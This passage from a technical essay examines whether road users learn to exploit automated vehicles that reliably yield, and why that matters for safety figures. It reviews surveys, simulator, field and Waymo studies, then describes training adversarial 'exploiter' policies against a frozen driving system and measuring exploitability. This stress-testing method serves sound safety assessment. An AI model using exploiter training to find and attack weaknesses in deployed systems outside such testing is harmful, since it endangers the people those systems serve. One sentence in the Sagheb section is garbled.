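In an invented example, a pedestrian loses 1 point by waiting for a car to pass and 10,000 points by being hit. If the car yields with probability $y$, the pedestrian loses an average of $10{,}000 \times (1-y)$ points by stepping out. This is less than the 1 point lost by waiting only if $y$ exceeds 0.9999.

Human drivers yield with probability 0.99, so the expected loss from stepping out in front of one is 100, and almost everybody waits. Perhaps 1 pedestrian in 10,000 steps out anyway, through inattention or bad judgment. The AV yields with probability 0.99999, so the expected loss from stepping out in front of it is only 0.1, which is less than the loss from waiting.

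| | Pedestrians who step out | Car fails to yield | Harm per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| AV on the day of release | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| AV after people adapt | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

A simulation in which pedestrians behave as they do around human drivers gives the middle row. If 1 pedestrian in 10 then learns to step out, the injury rate rises a thousandfold and the AV loses its entire advantage over human drivers, even though the car is as reliable as before. If every pedestrian stepped out, the AV would injure people ten times as often as human drivers do now.

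The pedestrians are still better off by their own measure. Their average loss per encounter, counting both delay and injury, falls from about 1.01 with human drivers to about 0.91 with the AV after they adapt. They have taken the benefit of the safer car as saved time. A city might be happy with that, but a company that promised one injury in a billion encounters would have broken its promise.

The result depends heavily on the penalty assigned to being hit. If it were a million instead of 10,000, the threshold would be 0.999999, and the AV in this example wouldn't reach it. The experiments above don't come close to showing which figure is better. The result also depends on whether people can recognise the AV. If they can't, they have to base their decision on the average car, and stepping out is worthwhile only once AVs make up 99.1% of traffic.

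Drivers have a lower threshold than pedestrians because a car body protects them. If a driver's loss from a collision is 500, pushing in is worthwhile once the other car's probability of yielding exceeds 0.998. Drivers may therefore start to exploit an AV that does not yet yield reliably enough for pedestrians to do so. Camara and Fox similarly argue that buying a heavy SUV can be rational for people in a hurry, because they feel less at risk and other road users give way to them.

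The example also assumes that people know how reliable the AV is, which they can't learn from their own experience. Someone would have to see about 30,000 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the AV yields more than 99.99% of the time. People will instead judge by a few dozen encounters, news reports and what their friends say. They may believe that an AV always stops when it fails once in a thousand times. If 1 in 10 of them then steps out, the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate with human drivers.

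Assuming that the AV's reliability stays constant favours the AV. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before it reacts. If people who trust the car start stepping out closer to it, it will fail to stop in time more often, even with the same software.

### How much a small shift can matter

Evidence that people's behaviour will change only slightly guarantees little about the safety figure, as a short calculation shows, so an assessor may still need to consider the psychology.

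Suppose an encounter has $T$ steps, and at each step the counterpart chooses an action with probabilities that depend on what has happened so far. Suppose also that after release these probabilities differ from the tested ones by at most $d$ in *total variation*, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. If a driver braked 50% of the time and accelerated 50% of the time in testing, and now brakes 49.9% of the time and accelerates 50.1%, then $d$ is 0.001.

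Now imagine the tested counterpart and the changed one side by side, each facing an identical copy of the system, with the same luck in everything else. At the first step, one can draw their two actions together so that each action has the right probability and the two agree with probability at least $1-d$. If they agree, the two encounters are still identical, and the same argument applies to the next step. The chance that they agree at all $T$ steps is at least $(1-d)^T$, and in that case both encounters end in harm or neither does. The harm probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the chance of a disagreement somewhere:

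$$\big|P_{\text{after}}(\text{harm}) - P_{\text{test}}(\text{harm})\big| \le 1-(1-d)^T$$

An eight-second encounter with ten decisions per second has 80 steps. With $d = 0.001$, the bound is 7.7%, which is far too high to support a claim of one in a million. That claim would require $d$ to be about 0.0000000125. To be 95% confident that even a single action has a probability that low, the assessor would have to observe roughly 240 million decisions without seeing it, and this would have to hold in every kind of situation.

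A cleverer proof can't improve the bound without more information, because changes with the same $d$ can affect safety differently. Suppose a driver now has a 0.1% chance at each step of swerving into the AV so suddenly that a crash is unavoidable. If the probability of harm was zero before, it rises to exactly 7.7%. If the driver instead has a 0.1% chance at each step of scratching their nose, $d$ is the same but the probability of harm doesn't rise.

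The assessor therefore has to know which behaviour shifts and how dangerous it is. Let $\Delta$ be the most that any single action can change the probability of harm, assuming that the counterpart behaves as in the test afterwards. The probability of harm then changes by at most $T \times d \times \Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 1 in 100,000, as it is for stepping out in the crosswalk example, a shift of 0.001 at each of 80 steps adds at most 0.8 in a million. If people start to step out a few metres in front of the car, $\Delta$ is close to 1 and the bound no longer guarantees safety.

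Scripted simulation works well for measuring how dangerous an action is. Testers can make every simulated pedestrian step out, at many distances, and count the collisions, but this doesn't tell them how many people will step out. Behaviour that is rare in the test deserves the most attention because its frequency can multiply the most. An action that occurs in one encounter in 10,000 can become 10,000 times as common, whereas one that already occurs in half of encounters can only double.

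### Two warnings from economics

Economists have argued about this problem since at least 1976, when Robert Lucas criticised predicting the effects of a new policy from relationships in past data. People had formed their habits under the old policy, and those habits could change under the new one. For example, past data often showed low unemployment when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices to match, so the extra jobs may not last.

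The share of pedestrians who step out in front of cars is a relationship of this kind. It comes from streets where drivers sometimes fail to yield, and there is no reason for it to stay the same where cars almost always yield. The usual response to the Lucas critique is to model what people want and know, then use that to predict their behaviour under the new policy. The crosswalk example does this by keeping the penalties of 1 and 10,000 fixed while behaviour changes. The approach is sound in principle, but its predictions can't be precise when estimates of the penalty for a collision run from 3 seconds to nearly infinity.

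Engineering studies implied that devices such as seat belts should have cut road deaths considerably. In a 1975 article on American car safety rules, Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset almost all of this benefit by taking more risks. He found some evidence that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did. His conclusion is the strongest version of *risk compensation*, the idea that people become less careful when they feel better protected.

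The size of this effect has been in dispute ever since. There is evidence that drivers compensate somewhat, for example by following more closely when their cars have anti-lock brakes. But the effect is usually much smaller than the benefit of the safety measure, and the near-total offset Peltzman found looks like an exception. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that people will cancel out the safety benefits of AVs.

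Applying a percentage from seat belts to AVs would also be a mistake. If a device reduces deaths per crash by 20%, 25% more crashes cancel the benefit. In the crosswalk example, people would have to step out a thousand times as often to cancel it. That sounds much less likely, but they start from a very low rate and save time whenever they step out. The risks also fall on different people. A driver with better brakes may endanger somebody else, whereas a pedestrian who steps out mainly risks their own life and may stop doing it after hearing of an accident.

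### When the software changes too

Lucas and Peltzman were mostly concerned with people's response to a given policy. The maker of an AV keeps updating its software, partly on the basis of how people reacted to the last version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such a process settles down for predictive models. Each round of retraining picks the settings $\theta$ that work best on $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, the population produced by the last ones:

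$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)\big)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the population it produces. The two differ in one of the paper's examples, where a model predicts that an event has probability $\tfrac12 + \theta$ for one group of people and $\tfrac12 - \theta$ for another. The true probabilities are $\tfrac12 \pm (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

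With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and settles at about 0.2222. The optimal value is 0.25. Predictions made with 0.25 are slightly wrong, but they make people more predictable, so the average squared error is 0.2000 instead of 0.2006. The difference is tiny here, but in general a stable model need not be the best one. By the same logic, an AV maker could reach a version that further retraining would not change but that still exceeds the maker's collision limit.

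Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the population moves when the model changes by one unit. $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining changes the model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as much as the round before. If that factor is one half, the changes shrink about a thousandfold in ten rounds. If it is 1 or more, the model may never settle.

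The population's movement is measured with the *Wasserstein distance*, which takes account of how far things move. If every pedestrian stands a centimetre closer to the kerb, the Wasserstein distance is small, but the total variation distance could be as large as between two completely different populations.

The condition is hard to meet when people act on a threshold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the model's setting is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining moves the setting back and forth between 1 and 0 forever. If pedestrians all had the same threshold of 0.9999, they would switch just as suddenly once an update took the AV's reliability past it. Real pedestrians differ in how they weigh delay against danger, which should make the response more gradual. How gradual depends on how many of them have thresholds close to the AV's actual reliability.

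Modern driving software also tends to rely on neural networks, whose loss generally doesn't curve upwards everywhere in the way the theorem requires. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still settle without that kind of loss, under a somewhat different assumption about how the population responds.

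All these results take the population's response as given. Perdomo and colleagues tested theirs on simulated loan applicants and chose how strongly the applicants would react, but the response of road users has to be measured.

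## Measuring whether people change their behaviour around automated vehicles

Most studies, from questionnaires to recordings of real traffic, compare how people treat AVs with how they treat human drivers. A difference that exists on the first day is part of the first of the two gaps, the error in describing people as they are at release. Few studies observe people both before and after they have had a chance to learn what the AV does, which is necessary to find out whether their behaviour changes.

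### What people say they would do

Surveys are the cheapest method. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises an online survey of 493 people in Australia. Respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car, and they thought doing so was less dangerous. Similarly, 998 drivers surveyed in China and South Korea reported a greater intention to bully AVs than to bully human drivers. That intention correlated only weakly with their attitude towards AVs, so a company probably can't use opinion polls about the technology to predict how people will drive around it.

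*Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports a web-based experiment with 36 drivers. Those with an aggressive or moderate driving style were more likely to act aggressively towards AVs than towards human drivers, but they also felt more anxious and less comfortable around AVs. Some of them may therefore act aggressively because they want to get away from the AV, not because they see it as an easy target.

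Answers also depend heavily on the details of the question. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 0.65% of respondents said they would cross immediately in front of a fully driverless car, and 8.50% said so when the car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians. The percentages fit a sample of 153 people, so this is a rise from 1 person to 13. The respondents were much more cautious than Millard-Ball predicted when he argued that pedestrians will walk out in front of AVs, but few of them can have had much experience of such cars.

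I wouldn't put much weight on any of this when judging a safety figure.

None of these surveys gives a rate of risky crossings that a tester could use in a simulation. A stronger intention on a questionnaire scale could mean one extra risky crossing a year or one a day, and people answer the questions without facing a real car.

### Games for money

In an economic game, people's choices affect what they earn. For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play such games online, once each, against either another person or an AI agent. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each, or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. Each point was worth two cents.

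Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when the first player was a person, compared with 34% when it was an AI agent. Distrust doesn't explain the difference, because 83% had expected the AI agent to cooperate, compared with 79% for a human. According to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), the project ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, and people reported little guilt about letting the AI agent down.

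The researchers also tested Chicken, the game that Millard-Ball used for crosswalks. Both players got 70 points if both gave way and nothing if neither did. If only one gave way, that player got 20 and the other got 100. In this game, 69% of people gave way to a human and 56% to an AI agent. This result is much less secure than the one from the Trust game, because the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it almost exactly at the usual limit of 0.05. The worst outcome was also only a score of zero, so the game is a poor model of situations where someone could be hit by a car.

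How people treat AI agents seems to depend on their nationality. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and another game with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 66% of second players shared with a human and 56% with an AI agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese players who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for the Americans in the earlier experiments. If the same holds in traffic, evidence of how people behave around automated vehicles in Phoenix may not apply in Tokyo.

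People respond to how an agent behaves as well as to whether it is labelled a machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically*, people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and knew whether the partner was a machine. They cooperated with agents designed to act fairly about as much as with humans, but less with agents that always cooperated. This is somewhat worrying for cars that always give way, because people may cooperate less with them too.

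Karpus, Krüger and colleagues used single encounters because people in repeated games also think about reputation and retaliation, which makes it harder to tell why they cooperate. Their results therefore describe the attitude people bring to a first meeting with a machine, before they have learned anything about that machine.

### Driving simulators

In the GATEway project in London, people drove through a virtual copy of the Greenwich Peninsula with varying shares of AVs in the traffic. Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don't 'bully' autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that most didn't change how they drove. A few pulled out into smaller gaps at junctions when there were more AVs around, and some of these drivers said they felt more confident pulling out in front of an AV. But drivers did not necessarily pull out in front of AVs more readily than in front of other cars. Nick Reed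 of the Transport Research Laboratory, which ran the trial, thought that people found AVs hard to recognise or didn't yet understand how they behave. Under either explanation, the result is weak evidence of how people would drive after sharing the road with AVs for a year.

Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, studied 18 drivers on a simulated Swedish motorway. Each drove among black cars representing human drivers and among red cars representing AVs. Drivers who joined from a slip road followed other cars by an average of 2.3 seconds in human traffic and 1.3 seconds among AVs. For drivers who started on the main road, the average rose from 3.0 seconds in human traffic to 3.5 among AVs.

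Over 90% of the comparisons within individual drivers were statistically significant, but some drivers left more room among AVs and others left less. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they compare many measurements from one drive with many from another, and measurements taken moments apart are not independent. Two drives by the same person through identical traffic might well differ "significantly" too. The simulated AVs also drove more slowly and changed lanes less often than the simulated humans, so the participants may have been responding to how the traffic moved rather than to its being automated.

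People respond to how an AV moves. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) described drivers' acceleration as a linear function of what the two cars were doing. The function differed significantly between AVs that yielded, AVs that didn't, and AVs that responded to the driver. Testers could use such a function to control a simulated driver, but that driver would still be scripted.

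In *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022) made the supposedly automated and human-driven cars drive identically, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the cars moved. Participants had to turn left through oncoming traffic at 100 junctions under time pressure, with a one-euro bonus for each block of ten they finished in time. The researchers told them that the yellow cars were AVs, and that these drove defensively and braked faster than humans.

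The gap that drivers accepted half the time was 3.09 seconds in front of an AV and 3.08 seconds in front of a human driver. Yet 7 of the 12 participants in the analysis said they preferred to turn in front of AVs. People's accounts of their own driving may be unreliable, but the experiment was also badly suited to finding a difference. It offered gaps of 1 to 3 seconds and of 3.5 to 6 seconds, with few of the longer ones. If drivers refused most of the short gaps and took most of the long ones, the halfway point would be just above 3 seconds for both kinds of car, even if people felt quite differently about them. An earlier simulator study with 17 drivers under time pressure found that people were more likely to accept a gap in front of an AV.

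The participants also wore sensors that measured blood flow in the brain. A statistical model used these signals to classify whether someone was turning in front of an AV or a human driver, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Unni and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how people value the two actions. It might also reflect a simpler response to the cars' appearance, since every AV was yellow and had no visible driver.

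### A field test with a fake AV

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) used a fake AV on a real road, so that the supposed AV and the ordinary car would move alike. The same professional drove the same Toyota Prius throughout. For the AV runs, the team added a dummy laser scanner and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to make his hands less visible. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet Dutch road and met the Prius ten times each, including a practice run. The Prius appeared as an AV in six of these runs.

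At the start of each run, the participant waited at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out. Participants indicated significantly smaller gaps for the supposed AV. After overtaking it, they also moved back into its lane at a shorter distance ahead. When following the car, they kept about the same distance whether it looked automated or not.

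Soni and colleagues plausibly explain this pattern by suggesting that trust in the AV's brakes matters only when a driver pulls in front of it, because he then relies on the AV to keep its distance. A driver who follows an AV has to keep the distance himself. But other small field tests have found shorter following distances behind AVs. In one, with ten drivers in China, people who believed in the technology followed more closely and sceptics stayed further back. Soni and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect, because their satellite positioning was accurate only to about 4 metres.

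What participants read about the car also affected their behaviour. Before the last three AV runs, some read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. Their average indicated gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Those who read that the car sometimes failed to detect things showed no significant change, perhaps because they could see a person in the driver's seat. Each group had only eight or nine people, so this is only weak evidence that people judge AVs partly by what they read and hear.

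There is also some sign of learning from experience. Over successive encounters, drivers who slowed down behind the AV before overtaking it left less distance when they pulled back in, while drivers who overtook without slowing down showed no such decrease. Since the car drove the same way under both labels, participants had little to learn about the AV in particular, and they may just have become more comfortable with the test.

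The result is limited because all the participants were men, most had a background in science or technology, and they "accepted" a gap only by making a hand gesture, which put nobody at risk. It also applies only to AVs that people can recognise. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes another field experiment, on car-following, in which drivers responded differently to an AV only when they could see that it was one.

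### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

The most direct evidence of learning comes from a less realistic setting. In their first user study, Sagheb and colleagues had people meet a simulated AV 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, in varying order. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching an animation of the start of each encounter and then choosing from a menu whether to yield or try to pass.

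The AV was trying to slow people down. At each moment, its reward was

$$r_{\text{AV}} = -(\text{human's speed}) - 10 \times [\text{collision}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The AV assumed that the human was maximising the score shown on the screen:

$$r_{\text{human}} = (\text{human's speed}) - 10 \times [\text{off the road}] - 100 \times [\text{collision}]$$

The AV planned its move assuming that the human would then make the best possible reply. Since the penalty for a collision was ten times larger for the human than for the AV, moving into the human's path was a good way to make them brake. The AV treated each of the 36 encounters as a new game and used the same model of the human in all of them.

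This worked at first, but by the last encounter online participants passed the AV significantly more often than in the first, averaged over the three settings. The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. In all three settings, the ten drivers with steering wheels got significantly further along the road in the last encounter than in the first. Sagheb and colleagues write that the online participants learned to ignore the AV, while the drivers learned to anticipate and avoid it.

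This study comes closest to measuring the transition rule $T$ from the first section, which describes how the population changes in response to a fixed policy. The same people met the same AV repeatedly, and the AV's policy stayed fixed, so any change had to come from the people. Sagheb and colleagues had the drivers practise without the AV until they consistently reached expert-level scores, to guard against the possibility that they were only getting better at using the simulator.

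The study had no comparison group that met a human driver with the same pushy style, so it shows that people learn about a car, but not that they learn differently about AVs. It compared only the first and last encounters, which gives little information about how fast people learned or whether they had stopped changing. Participants could lose points but faced no risk of injury. The overall test for the steering-wheel drivers also treats 30 results from 10 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, although the separate tests for each setting don't have this problem.

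The direction of the learning also needs care. These people learned to stand up to an AV that pushed in, whereas the worry about most real AVs is that people will learn to push in front of a car that gives way. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that a consistently defensive car could make people more aggressive, but this experiment didn't test it. It seems likely to me

an something for defensive cars all the same, because people who can learn within 36 encounters that a pushy car's threats are empty can presumably also learn that a polite car stops.

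An AV that plans with a fixed model of people will keep expecting them to brake when they no longer do. The reported results cover yielding and progress, so they don't show whether this led to more collisions. Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to let the AV keep updating its model of the human.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Recordings of real traffic avoid the problem of artificial risk. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings that Waymo has published. They looked for moments when a human driver changed lanes in front of the Waymo, or in front of another human-driven car within 75 metres of it. They measured the gap between the car cutting in and the car behind it at the moment the front car crossed into the lane.

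| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The 2-metre difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it remains among cut-ins where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h (7.51 metres in front of the Waymo, against 9.25 metres). But it is small compared with the variation between cut-ins. In a random pair with one cut-in of each kind, the one in front of the Waymo has the smaller gap about 57% of the time.

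Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for why drivers take shorter gaps in front of an AV. Drivers may be exploiting the AV, taking gaps they wouldn't take in front of a person because they know it won't speed up to block them. Or they may have recalibrated, correctly judging that a smaller gap is safe because the AV brakes smoothly and reliably. The paper argues that the difference doesn't matter to an engineer, because the AV has to cope with shorter gaps either way. That is true of the gaps already in the data, but the difference matters for predicting later ones. A driver who is judging risk should back off after a near miss, while one who is relying on the AV to give way may not, as long as it did.

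The paper's own data contradict its claim that drivers approach the AV at a higher "closing speed", which it offers as evidence for exploitation. It defines the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind, so a positive number means that the car in front is pulling away. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. A driver who moves in 7 metres ahead while going 7 km/h faster is merging fairly considerately.

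Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, which is also evidence against bullying. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's reliable braking prevents such gaps from lasting. The way they chose the recordings may be a simpler explanation. They kept only those in which the Waymo drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds, but they didn't require this of the other cars, so some of those may have been in slow queues, where everybody leaves short gaps.

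The Waymo's driving may account for much of the 2 metres. As Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves more space ahead of it than human drivers do, which could let drivers move in closer to it. The recordings also include only successful cut-ins. If a human driver closes the gap to block someone, that attempt is missing from the data, but the same attempt in front of a Waymo succeeds and is recorded. People could therefore be changing lanes in the same way in front of Waymos and human drivers.

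The study's measurements are also inconsistent. It gives a median of 12.10 metres for the smallest distance during the lane change in front of the Waymo, but the smallest distance can't be larger than the distance at entry. Perhaps one is measured between the cars' centres and the other between their bumpers. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite Soni and colleagues as having found shorter following distances behind an AV, but the Dutch test found no such difference.

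Even if the drivers' behaviour explained the whole 2-metre difference, the study couldn't show that they had learned anything. It compares two kinds of target in one set of recordings and doesn't follow any driver over time, so the drivers might have left shorter gaps the first time they saw a Waymo. The dataset was first described in 2021, when most people on those roads had probably met few driverless cars, so the result may also be weak evidence about drivers in San Francisco now.

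### What two metres are worth

The following calculation is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the 2 metres matter. Suppose that a car cuts in and the AV is travelling 7 m/s (25 km/h) faster. The AV takes 0.75 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7.6 m/s², while the car ahead holds its speed. Before the AV has matched that speed, the gap shrinks by

$$7 \times 0.75 + \frac{7^2}{2 \times 7.6} = 5.25 + 3.22 \approx 8.5\ \text{m}$$

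The AV avoids a collision at a gap of 9.57 metres, the median in front of human-driven cars, but at 7.58 metres, the median in front of the Waymo, it hits the other car with a speed difference of about 3.7 m/s (13 km/h).

With the same delay and braking, both gaps are enough to avoid a crash at closing speeds below about 6.4 m/s and neither is enough above about 7.7 m/s, so the 2-metre difference matters only in the narrow range between those speeds. Closing speeds that high seem to be rare. In the few cut-ins where the Waymo was closing in, the median time to collision was about 10 seconds, which corresponds to a closing speed of less than 1 m/s at a gap of 7.58 metres.

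The AV's reaction time matters as much as the gap. UN Regulation 157 assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². With those values, an AV closing at 7 m/s needs only 6.5 metres, so either median gap would be enough. To work out how a shift in gaps changes a safety figure, an assessor has to combine the whole distribution of gaps, not just the two medians, with the closing speeds and that particular AV's brakes.

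### Pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrians and cyclists risk the most harm if they misjudge an AV, and not all of them take advantage of machines. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of people and robots in transit spaces, notes that earlier research has repeatedly observed bystanders helping robots by clearing space and adjusting to their movements. The comparison with AVs is loose because delivery robots are slower and less dangerous than cars.

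Real robotaxis also don't always yield, although the crosswalk argument assumes they do. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco, recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in one week. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Someone who uses that crosswalk every day would learn to wait, or perhaps to step out more decisively so that the software predicts a crossing. Stepping out would be more dangerous, and one columnist's experience can't show which response people learn.

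The biggest gap in the research is data on the same road users over months. According to Rahmani and colleagues, there are no large-scale datasets yet that track how people interact with AVs over time and at different shares of AVs in traffic.

### What a decisive study would need

A convincing study would follow the same people through repeated encounters, include a human-driven car for comparison, and keep the AV's software unchanged. Some of the experiments above come close:

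| Study | Encounters per person | Human-driven comparison | Something to learn about the AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unni and colleagues | 100 junctions | Yes | No, both kinds of car drove identically |
| Soni and colleagues | 10 runs, 6 with the "AV" | Yes | No, the same person drove both |
| Sagheb and colleagues | 36 | No | Yes, the AV tried to slow people down |
| Alhuraish and colleagues | Unknown | Yes | Yes, but the study doesn't follow individuals |

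The easiest improvement would be to repeat Sagheb and colleagues' experiment with an AV that reliably gives way, and to tell half of the participants that a person is driving it. This would show whether people learn to exploit a car that gives way, and whether they learn faster when they think it is automated. Participants would still face no physical danger.

On real roads, researchers could start before a robotaxi service opens in a new city and recruit commuters whose route it will cover. With cameras in the commuters' cars, they could record how often each person pushes in front of an AV and in front of a human driver, in the first weeks and again after a year. If $A$ is the rate of pushing in front of AVs and $H$ the rate in front of human drivers, the effect of interest is

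$$(A_{\text{late}} - A_{\text{early}}) - (H_{\text{late}} - H_{\text{early}})$$

If $A$ rises from 1% to 4% while $H$ rises from 1% to 2%, perhaps because traffic has become heavier, then 2 of the 3 percentage points by which $A$ rose are specific to AVs.

Such a study would need about 3,900 encounters in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $A$ from 1% to 2% while $H$ stays at 1%. That figure assumes the encounters are independent, and the study would need more because encounters with the same driver resemble each other. It would need far fewer to detect a jump to 20%, as in the junction example at the start. The researchers would also have to record distances and speeds, since pushing in at 30 metres and at 5 metres have very different effects on the harm rate.

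Keeping the software unchanged may be the hardest condition to meet. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward at a crossing before the pedestrian had finished crossing, which he hadn't seen driverless cars do before. Waymo says it wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and behave more predictably. If people push in less after an update that makes the cars more assertive, they may have learned that the cars have changed, and researchers who ignore the update would conclude that people don't exploit AVs. A company is unlikely to withhold safety improvements from its whole fleet for a year, but it could keep the rules for giving way fixed on some routes and record every other change.

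## Testing against an opponent trained to defeat the system

A company that wants to release new software next month can't spend a year following commuters. It can instead train an artificial driver or pedestrian against the finished system over many simulated encounters, and measure how much harm this opponent learns to cause. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from games, where such opponents have repeatedly beaten programs that seemed extremely strong.

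### Freezing the system and training an exploiter

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, applied the following procedure to simulated robots, and it works for any system that runs in a simulator:

1. Freeze the system under test, so that its policy no longer changes.
2. Build it into the simulator. Whenever the opponent acts, the simulator gets the system's action from the frozen policy and works out what happens next.
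3. Reward the opponent for causing harm, and train it by reinforcement learning.
4. Pause the training at several points and measure the rate of harm in fresh encounters.

Freezing the AV's policy turns the contest into an ordinary learning problem for the opponent. Suppose the simulator computes the next situation as $F(x, a, b)$, where $x$ is the present situation, $a$ is the opponent's action and $b$ is the AV's action. With a frozen policy $p$, this becomes $F(x, a, p(x))$, which depends only on $x$ and $a$, so the AV is now part of the opponent's environment.

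The trained opponent, called an *exploiter*, approximates the *best response* to $p$, the policy that gives the opponent its highest payoff against $p$. Keeping $p$ fixed during training is realistic because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, makers of safety-critical systems usually validate one version and then leave it unchanged. The result applies only to that version, so an updated system needs a new exploiter.

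Let $e_B$ be the exploiter after a training budget of $B$, counted in encounters or computing time. The test should report the whole curve of $R(p, e_B)$ against $B$, where $R(p, e_B)$ is the harm rate when the exploiter replaces the population $s$. The worst case alone doesn't show how much training an opponent needs to reach it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the same worst case, but an opponent needs far more training to beat the strong one.

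### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the winner of each game of rock-paper-scissors gains one point and the loser loses one. One policy plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, while another chooses at random. Both average zero against a scripted opponent that also plays at random, so running more games would not distinguish them.

An exploiter quickly reveals the difference between the two policies. It learns to play paper against the 60/20/20 policy, winning 60% of games and losing 20%, for an average gain of 0.4 points per game. No strategy gives it an average gain against the random policy.

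*Exploitability* is how much worse a policy does against its best-responding opponent than equilibrium play would do. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

$$\text{exploitability}(p) = v^* - \min_e v(p, e)$$

where $v(p, e)$ is the average score of $p$ against opponent $e$, and $v^*$ is the average that equilibrium play guarantees. Here $v^*$ is zero, so the 60/20/20 policy has an exploitability of 0.4 and the random policy has none.

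Small weaknesses take much longer to find. When the exploiter plays paper against the 60/20/20 policy, it can distinguish its gain from luck at the usual 95% level after about 16 games. Against a policy that plays 34/33/33, the gain is 0.01 points per game, and the exploiter needs about 26,000 games.

A policy with low exploitability can still fail to take advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, random play only ties on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round.

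This kind of test suits driving poorly, because driving isn't a contest in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Gleave and colleagues restricted themselves to such contests because even the best possible driving policy may be exploitable. For example, a driver willing to crash can always ram a parked car. An exploiter test of a driving system therefore needs limits on what the opponent may do, and the result depends on those limits.

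### Poker programs that looked evenly matched

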